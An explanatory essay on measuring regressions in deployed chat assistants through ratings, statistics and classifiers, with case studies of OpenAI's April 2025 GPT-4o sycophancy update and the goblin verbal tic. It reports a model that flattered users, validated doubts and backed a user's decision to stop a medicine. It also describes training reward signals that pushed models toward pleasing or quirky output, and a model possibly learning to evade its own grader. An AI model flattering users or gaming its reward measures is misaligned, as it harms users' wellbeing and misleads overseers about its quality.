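Most chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. A thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers can measure bad ratings as a share of all responses or only of rated responses. If a redesign makes the buttons harder to find, bad ratings will fall as a share of all responses even if the answers are no better, but may hardly change as a share of ratings.

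Some products ask users to rate a whole session. This suits coding agents, because every step can look sensible even when the finished program doesn't run. Other products sometimes show a user two replies side by side, as Chatbot Arena does, and ask which is better. Users' rising standards should have little effect on these comparisons, because the user judges both replies at the same time.

Developers can also count what users do without being asked for feedback. Users often regenerate a response (request another answer to the same prompt) because the first answer was poor, but someone choosing a name for a cat may just want more names. A user who leaves after one reply may have got what they came for. Heavier use can be a bad sign, since a user who needs three attempts at a task sends more messages than someone who succeeds on the first.

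Retention is the share of users who return after a set time, such as a week or a month. It covers people who never press a rating button. But prices, school holidays and rival products affect it too, and the developer may release several more changes during the month it takes to measure one-month retention.

### Why a small fault disappears in an average

Suppose users give a bad rating to a share *p*₀ of normal responses and a share *p*₁ of faulty ones. If a fault affects a share *f* of traffic, the bad-rating rate for the whole service is

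(1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f* *p*₁ = *p*₀ + *f*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The overall rate therefore moves by only *f*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). With invented rates of *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 3%, the fault triples bad ratings in the traffic it affects. The overall rate rises from 1.000% to 1.016% if the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, and to 1.32% if it affects 16%. Those two shares come from a real incident in August 2025, when a routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model at first and 16% in its worst hour.

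A developer comparing two periods has to decide how much error to accept. A common choice is 5% significance, which means that an unchanged service produces a false result one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means that the test finds a real change of the expected size four times in five. With bad-rating rates of *p*₀ in one group and *p* in the other, each group then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*(1 − *p*)] / (*p* − *p*₀)²

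responses. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Comparison | Bad-rating rates | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after a fault that affects 0.8% | 1.000% and 1.016% | about 6 million |
| All traffic before and after a fault that affects 16% | 1.00% and 1.32% | about 18,000 |
| Healthy servers and affected servers | 1% and 3% | under 800 |

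Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fault that affects half as much traffic takes about four times as many responses to detect. Comparing servers with each other avoids diluting the fault's effect across all traffic. Even if the affected servers receive only 0.8% of traffic, they will have produced 800 responses by the time the service has handled 100,000.

The direct comparison works only if the developer has recorded which server produced each response and thinks to compare servers. It can also miss faults that aren't tied to particular servers. The sessions hit by the Claude Code bug of March 2026, for example, could have been spread across every server, in which case no server's average would have stood out. To find that bug in the ratings, someone would have had to group sessions by how long they had been idle.

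### Variation from day to day

Six million responses is not many for a large service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in the spring of 2025, and a service of that size would collect 6 million responses within a few hours. If the formula accounted for everything that affects detection, such a company could detect even the 0.8% fault on the day it began.

But the formula assumes that only the fault and chance differ between the two periods. People use the model for different work on Mondays and Saturdays, more students use it before exams, and a news story can bring many new users. If these influences make the true bad-rating rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, a rise of 0.016 points is about half the size of an ordinary day's variation. To detect that rise from daily rates with the same significance level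 and power, the developer would need about 55 days on each side of the change, however many responses it handled each day.

One user's ratings tend to be similar, so ten ratings from one person give a developer less information than ten from different people. If each user rates ten responses and the correlation between their ratings is 0.1, the developer needs nearly twice as many responses as if each rating came from a different user.

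Comparing two groups over the same days removes most of the daily variation, which is a strong argument for A/B tests. Comparing servers is less reliable because they rarely receive traffic at random. If the routing software sends long requests to certain machines, those machines may get worse ratings because long requests are harder. However, an A/B test cannot detect a fault in a serving stack that both versions share, because the ratings of both versions fall together.

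### Watching for a change of unknown date

Comparing two periods works when the developer knows the date of the change. An accidental fault can begin on any day, so the developer has to keep monitoring. Repeating an ordinary significance test every morning raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who tests a growing set of data ten times at the 5% level will find a "significant" difference at least once about 19% of the time, even when nothing has changed.

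Statisticians have designed rules for this kind of monitoring. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up the amounts by which recent readings exceed the normal level:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is the bad-rating rate on day *t*, *μ* is the normal rate, and *k* is an allowance, usually half the smallest rise worth catching. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good weeks cannot lower it enough to hide a later fault. The rule raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold *h*.

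Suppose the normal rate is 1.00%, its daily standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, and the developer wants to catch a lasting rise of that size. The developer sets *k* at 0.025 points and *h* at 0.25 points. A hypothetical week might go like this.

| Day | Bad-rating rate | Running sum, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.06% | 0.035 |
| 4 | 1.08% | 0.090 |
| 5 | 1.04% | 0.105 |
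| 6 | 1.09% | 0.170 |
| 7 | 1.11% | 0.255 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, although no single day's rate looks unusual. If daily rates are independent and follow a bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 940 days and detects a lasting rise of 0.05 points after about 10 days on average. A simpler rule that triggers only when one day's rate is three standard deviations above normal has a similar false alarm rate, about one in 740 days, but takes about 44 days to detect the same rise.

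CUSUM depends on a sound estimate of the normal rate. If users' standards rise steadily, the sum will eventually cross the threshold even if the model hasn't regressed. Re-estimating the normal rate every week could prevent this, but then the estimate would absorb a slow regression, which would never trigger an alarm. Monitoring the difference between the current model and an unchanged reference model, as Chen and colleagues' correction for drift suggests, avoids much of this problem but requires keeping the old model running.

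### False alarms from many slices

Small faults are easiest to detect in the part of the traffic they affect, so a developer has good reason to divide its traffic finely. Five products, ten regions and four kinds of hardware make 200 slices. If staff test each slice every week at the 5% significance level, they should expect about ten false alarms a week on a healthy service. Engineers who have to investigate that many false alarms will soon ignore the alerts.

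One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to about 5%. In the comparison between healthy and affected servers, this raises the requirement from under 800 responses per group to about 2,000. That is still far fewer than the 6 million responses needed for the overall average, although collecting them could take weeks in a slice with little traffic.

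CUSUM has the same problem, because a false alarm every 940 days in each of 200 slices means one roughly every five days overall. Doubling the threshold *h* would reduce this to about one every two years across all the slices, but would also raise the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from about 10 days to about 20. These figures again assume a bell curve, but real daily rates have more extreme days, such as when an outage angers many users at once, so a developer should expect more false alarms than calculated.

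After a general complaint, staff who believe something is wrong may search through slices until they find one with bad ratings, and among 200 slices there will nearly always be one by chance. To avoid being misled, they can treat that slice as a guess and test it on the next few days' data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these methods assume that users give worse ratings when behaviour gets worse. That assumption failed for an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's own account is the main source for what happened inside the company.

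The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentioned better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in technical subjects, but users noticed that the model had also become sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) describes how its replies quickly became a joke on social media. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae (2026) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

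OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday 28 April they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Sam Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to MacRumors.

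The likely cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's post gives no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

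Before release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI usually judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which can favour a model that pleases people. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't asked them to look for it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

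OpenAI followed the favourable numbers despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. How much weight the testers deserved at the time depends on how often they had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI did not report. If they had misgivings about every release, this warning would have been weak evidence. But it concerned something that the other checks did not measure, which is a good reason to investigate before releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people.

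### When users like the fault

The dilution formula describes this case too. Suppose users rate 1% of ordinary replies badly but only 0.6% of flattering ones. If an update makes half of all replies flattering, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. With about 35,000 responses in each group, an A/B test would probably find a statistically significant improvement. Collecting more responses would make the developer surer of the wrong conclusion, because the problem is the choice of measure.

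A canary release would not have solved this either, because staff who watched only approval ratings would have had no reason to stop it. OpenAI did not say in its account whether the ratings fell that weekend or staff were responding mainly to users' public posts.

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to help train the GPT-4o update and to help evaluate it. Training on a measure tends to improve that measure whether or not the model becomes more helpful, so a later rise in the ratings is weak evidence of greater helpfulness. A developer needs at least one measure of quality that it does not use in training.

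Later research suggests that the preference for agreeable answers is common. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* (roughly, "Do you find ChatGPT too much of a bootlicker?") describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The study found that 11 models sided with people who described personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. Its 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

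Users preferring a model's answers is reasonable evidence that the model has not got worse in matters of taste, such as how many emoji a reply contains. It is much less convincing when an answer encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, because the person's approval at that moment is weak evidence about the consequences. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published standard for its models, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update was a regression by the company's rules whether or not users enjoyed it.

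In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people tire of flattery or learn that the advice was bad. Retention would be a poor measure of satisfaction, though, because flattery may also keep people coming back. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT unusually flattering in order to keep users, including minors, on the service for as long as possible. If the allegation is even partly right, a sycophantic model could do well on both ratings and retention.

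Speed can mislead in a similar way. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. People notice immediately when an answer is faster, but they may never discover a mistake in it. The same update accidentally reduced reasoning at the Extended setting, meant for people who wanted more, and OpenAI did not restore the old level until 4 February. If only a small share of traffic used Extended, lower ratings from those users would have had little effect on the overall rating, and higher ratings for faster replies at the other settings might have more than offset them.

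### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said it would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can see what the company publishes, but not how often a tester's doubts now stop a release.

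OpenAI has since published much more about individual updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a change on 3 October 2025 to how the default model handles emotional distress, and claimed that it reduced responses falling short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65–80%. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguished the July and August versions of models with the same name, which helps anyone trying to match complaints to a change. Some published results were unfavourable. When GPT-6 Luna replaced the previous model for ChatGPT's free users, OpenAI disclosed a fall from 0.927 to 0.734 on a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in under-18s, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

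That model became available to Free and Go users from 8 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 29 October, OpenAI updated it to give shorter answers with less flattery. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the new version only after using up their message allowance for the main model. OpenAI published an addendum to the model's safety report the same day, and Infobae reported its contents. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, but still fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for tests of health and mental-health conversations, in which higher scores are better.

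| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The fall of 3.05 points on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, less than half the fall. The fall of 0.8 points on HealthBench Professional is harder to interpret without a standard error.

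The addendum quantified the update's harm, but the release note gave no figures for its benefit. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's note contained neither sample conversations nor comparative results on flattery. Readers therefore had to take the company's word that the update had achieved its main purpose. Still, the release differed considerably from the one in April 2025, when OpenAI released a more flattering model without measuring flattery. In October 2026 it accepted a known loss of accuracy in exchange for less flattery and shorter answers, and disclosed the loss on the day of release.

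Live ratings might have given the opposite impression of the Luna update. Users who had enjoyed the compliments could have rated the new version lower, even though removing them was an improvement. The extra factual errors might have had little effect on ratings, since users often miss them.

Developers can also use bad ratings to decide what to test, but the results are easy to misread. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT on 23 November 2026, and Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports a large drop in invented facts on prompts for which users had previously flagged errors. The results were much less clear on other factual questions, and error rates in medicine, law and finance stayed close to those of GPT-6 Sol. If the flagged prompts came from an older model's failures, some of the drop could be a selection effect. Prompts that one model answered badly are hard for that model in particular,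 so another model of equal quality will tend to do better on them, though it may have weak spots of its own that nobody has flagged yet.

A count of a specific behaviour is less ambiguous than an approval rating. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company had intended the update to improve response length, and a survey asking users whether they liked the new length could easily have missed the problem.

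## Automated classifiers that count a behaviour in live traffic

Automated classifiers can reveal faults that users like, overlook or never report. For example, they can count flattering responses even when users rate them highly. But classifiers make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, a small change in their error rate can look like a regression.

### From conversations to a chart

The process starts with a sample of live traffic. A random sample is unbiased but contains few examples of anything rare. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will include about ten cases. The image-sharing site Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's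 system, which gives each post a risk score and samples high-scoring posts more often. The system then corrects for the uneven sample by weighting, which it can do because it sets each post's chance of selection. For the same number of labels, the weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations.

A program then labels each sampled conversation. The simplest method is a word match, which searches responses for a given word or phrase. It costs almost nothing, so it can run on every response, but it can't recognise flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary. A classifier, a small model trained on examples that people have labelled, can learn to recognise flattery but may need new examples if the definition changes. A language-model grader reads the conversation alongside a written definition and returns a label. Staff can rewrite the definition in an afternoon, but each label costs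 more than with the other two methods.

The program stores each label with the date, the product and the version of the assistant, and does not need to keep the conversation text. Pinterest also records which version of the labelling model, instructions and policy produced each label, so staff can tell whether the behaviour's rate changed at the same time as the way it was measured. Staff then plot the rate over time and mark each release on the chart.

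In typical set-ups, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area and can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate. If the rate changes by more than a set amount, the system alerts an engineer. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests counting can detect problems that don't appear in user reports.

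The developer also has to choose whether to count responses or conversations. If one response in a thousand shows a behaviour, about 0.5% of conversations with five responses will contain it, and about 1% of those with ten. A release that makes people chat for longer will therefore raise the share of affected conversations even if each response is as good as before, so counting responses is usually safer for detecting regressions.

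### What staff see and what the machine reads

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Microsoft researchers used classifiers to study conversations with the assistant Bing Copilot. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. The classifiers then ran on secure servers, and the researchers analysed files that held only labels and measurements. Every figure they reported covered more than 200 users.

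*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) labelled messages by topic in a similar way. It used about 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher saw the text of any message, according to a summary from Harvard. The researchers ran approved queries in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

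These arrangements protect people from curious employees, but software still processes the text, and the labels it produces can be sensitive too. If a company stores "possible suicidal intent" beside an account number, it holds health information about that person even after it deletes the conversation. It can avoid this by dropping the account number and keeping only totals, although a total for one small customer in one hour may still identify somebody.

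Adding noise to the totals gives stronger privacy protection but hides small differences. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image generation, published all its statistics under differential privacy. The noise made it impossible to compare categories precisely on measures such as the share of adjectives in a conversation. A developer with equally strict privacy settings would have the same trouble detecting a small change between two releases.

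Someone also has to read examples to check that the labels are right. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter critique of the paper of the same name, objects that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and that the people labelling them often disagreed. Such a small check may be tolerable for broad topics, since three topics made up nearly 80% of all conversations, but it would be useless for a rare fault. A classifier that wrongly flagged none of 149 ordinary conversations could still wrongly flag up to 2% of ordinary conversations in general use.

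### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of conversations with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of conversations without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

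prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, and its flagged rate rises from 0.6% to 0.7% after a release. The true prevalence has doubled, from about 0.11% to 0.22%, although the rise looks modest on a chart. False flags account for about 0.5 percentage points of both flagged rates.

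That conclusion depends on the specificity staying at 99.5%. If it fell to 99.4%, the flagged rate would rise by the same amount even if the assistant's behaviour had not changed.

| Situation | Flagged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.6% | 90% | 99.5% | about 0.11% |
| After it, if the behaviour has doubled | 0.7% | 90% | 99.5% | about 0.22% |
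| After it, if specificity has slipped | 0.7% | 90% | 99.4% | about 0.11% |

If a classifier's specificity drops by 0.1 percentage points, it wrongly flags one more of every thousand ordinary conversations. To detect that drop with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, people would have to check about 86,000 ordinary conversations from each release.

Reading flagged conversations would be far quicker. Before the release, about 17% of the flags were correct. Afterwards, about 29% would be correct if the behaviour had doubled, but about 14% if the classifier's specificity had fallen. Reviewers could usually tell which had happened by reading about 190 flagged conversations from each release, which might take a few days. Under rules as strict as Anthropic's consumer policy, the engineers investigating a fault would not be allowed to read them.

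### Rare behaviours and blind classifiers

False flags distort the measured rate more as a behaviour gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Missed cases matter less, because a labeller that misses a tenth of the cases lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the earlier example, the false-flag rate was more than 80% of the flagged rate.

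*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless near one case in a thousand unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports selected in an initial pass, where cases were about a thousand times more common. A developer can do something similar with a quick filter followed by a more thorough grader. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations show a fault, and the filter selects 10,000 conversations that include 900 of them. A grader with the accuracy in the earlier example would then produce about 810 correct flags and 45 false ones. Without the filter, it would produce 900 correct flags and nearly 5,000 false ones. But the filter misses 100 cases, and it could miss more if a new release words its responses differently.

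The correction also requires the classifier to detect some failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that checked customer-service-style agents handling transactions in live use. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. No adjustment can recover the true rate from a flagged rate of zero, which may mean that the product is healthy or that the classifier is missing the fault.

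Uncertainty about specificity can be just as damaging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It labelled 3 of the 94 pairs that people considered dissimilar as similar, a false-flag rate of 3.2%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers accounted for this by recalculating their results with many plausible values, and they set any corrected estimate below zero to zero. A test of that size would rule out almost no conclusion about a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

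### Checking the classifier again after a release

A classifier's accuracy can change when someone alters it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its protections sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This is a sensible fix, but if the same classifier's results are also charted over time, the flagged rate will jump on the day of the adjustment.

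Staff can catch such changes by keeping a fixed set of conversations and relabelling it at regular intervals. If the labels change while the text stays the same, the classifier must have changed or be inconsistent. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, staff relabel the same posts and send the most influential cases to experts before they accept the rise as real. Pinterest can also relabel older posts with a new classifier so that past and current results are comparable. A chat company that deletes text after 30 days can relabel only the last month of conversations, so it should run the old and new classifiers side by side for a while before switching.

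A fixed set will not reveal a change in the classifier's accuracy caused by a change in how the assistant writes. If a new release is more effusive but no more sycophantic, an unchanged classifier might mislabel ordinary politeness as flattery. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and language models judged whether they were right. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But one judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and when Fiedler corrected both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points less, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant.

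Estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Another method, which starts from human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true gap. Two releases of one assistant are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, and many classifiers are better than this judge. But when a behaviour is rare, even a difference of a tenth of a point in specificity can mislead. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before using the same correction for them.

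Ideally, the conversations for that check would come from live traffic. Pinterest has people check a random subsample of the posts it has just labelled, and Dobi and colleagues caution that sets chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates. Pinterest's staff can look at the sampled posts because users have already viewed them. A chat company with strict rules can use only conversations that users have agreed to share, or synthetic ones.

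A classifier that catches 95% of the obvious faults in submitted conversations might catch only 60% of the subtler faults that nobody reported. A company can produce 86,000 synthetic conversations without using anyone's data, but these rarely contain the odd requests and private jokes that confuse a classifier, so they are likely to make its specificity look too high. The most useful compromise is probably to have the new release answer prompts from consenting users and ask people to label the answers.

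Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement between an automated grader of factual claims and human checkers. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to spot more genuine errors than the checkers had. A developer that treated the human labels as the truth would have underestimated this grader's specificity.

### Changes in who uses the product

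Even an accurate count can rise without a regression, because the mix of topics can change. Suppose an assistant shows a behaviour in 0.05% of coding conversations and 0.5% of conversations about personal problems. If personal conversations grow from 20% to 30% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 0.14% to 0.185%, an increase of nearly a third, although the assistant behaves as before in both kinds of conversation. The developer can correct for this by recalculating the new rate with the old mix of topics. This requires a topic label for each conversation, and it cannot correct for changes within a topic, such as a rise in the share of advice seekers who are in serious distress.

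A change of users can also alter the classifier's accuracy. If students return in September and ask for help with persuasive essays, a classifier for manipulative language may wrongly flag the essays. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling often cause more day-to-day variation than the limited sample size does, so adding more labels may not help.

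An A/B test removes most of the difference between the users of the two models being compared. OpenAI used one to measure sycophancy in GPT-5. From a random sample of responses in early tests on live traffic, OpenAI estimated that sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5 than in the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI did not have this kind of evidence in April 2025.

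However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and it does not say whether a different grader produced the live measurement. If the same grader was used for both, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects, and the true improvement would then be smaller than measured.

### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI described emotional distress as hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare in ChatGPT's traffic. But *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on 27 October, gave estimates of it. The estimates accompanied an update to the default model, released on 3 October.

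| Subject | Users in a given week | Messages | Estimated fall in failing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The figures for users and messages mainly describe the people who use ChatGPT, so a rise in them would not by itself show that the model had got worse. The last column measures regressions more directly because it estimates how much less often the model's responses fell short of OpenAI's standards for these conversations, compared with the 15 August version.

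OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates considerably. It said the estimates might change materially and future figures might not be comparable. It also said that it tolerates some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where the test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

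The comparison fits because 0.01% of messages is one in 10,000. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages, a true rate of 0.01% would appear as 0.019%. OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the estimates. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper article on the announcement, converted the 0.07% of users into roughly 560,000 people a week, which makes the estimate seem more certain than it is.

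Missed cases probably distort the falls in failing responses less than they distort the estimates of prevalence. If a grader catches the same share of bad responses before and after an update, that share cancels out when the two rates are compared. False flags can still make the fall look smaller than it was. Suppose bad responses fall from 10% to 3%, a drop of 70%, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly fails 2% of good ones. The measured rate then falls from 11.8% to 4.9%, a drop of 58%.

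Clinicians also disagreed about which of the model's responses were bad, agreeing with each other 71–77% of the time. OpenAI attributed the 65% fall in bad responses about suicide and self-harm to new safeguards as well as the improved model, so the figure does not isolate the effect of retraining. Because OpenAI published only relative changes, readers can't tell whether the rate of bad responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

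OpenAI also graded both versions on difficult test conversations, where the share of acceptable mental-health responses rose from 27% to 93%. Failures fell by about 90% on this test, compared with 65% in live traffic. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious problem, and gives an unusually full account of how a count of live responses led to a cause. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use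 of "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT has so much traffic that a 175% rise is very unlikely to be chance. But OpenAI recalled that the prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time, and apparently did not pursue it for several months. That may have been reasonable, since few users would have noticed if the word had gone from one response in 100,000 to nearly three. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, and MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins* noted that even large increases might affect only a small share of responses.

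A word match also does not distinguish a bad habit from appropriate use of a word, such as mentioning goblins to someone planning a fantasy game. A popular new game about goblins could therefore have raised the count with no change to the model. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), identifying a tic requires repeated observations in comparable settings and a comparison with text written for similar purposes and readers.

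After the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users said the word appeared in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

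OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the concentration could also have come from the playful system prompt, or from fantasy fans choosing the Nerdy setting. To find out whether training was responsible, staff used the coding agent Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, intended to encourage the Nerdy personality, favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

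This explained the habit in Nerdy conversations but not the third of goblin mentions that came from elsewhere. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the model had apparently carried the habit over to its other answers. Some of those answers could then have become examples for further training, and OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's training data.

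The live count narrowed the search to one setting, and the model's training outputs then provided the evidence for the cause. In its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone reading users' conversations.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without a Nerdy setting. Employees testing it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people discovered the instruction in Codex after GPT-5.5's release.

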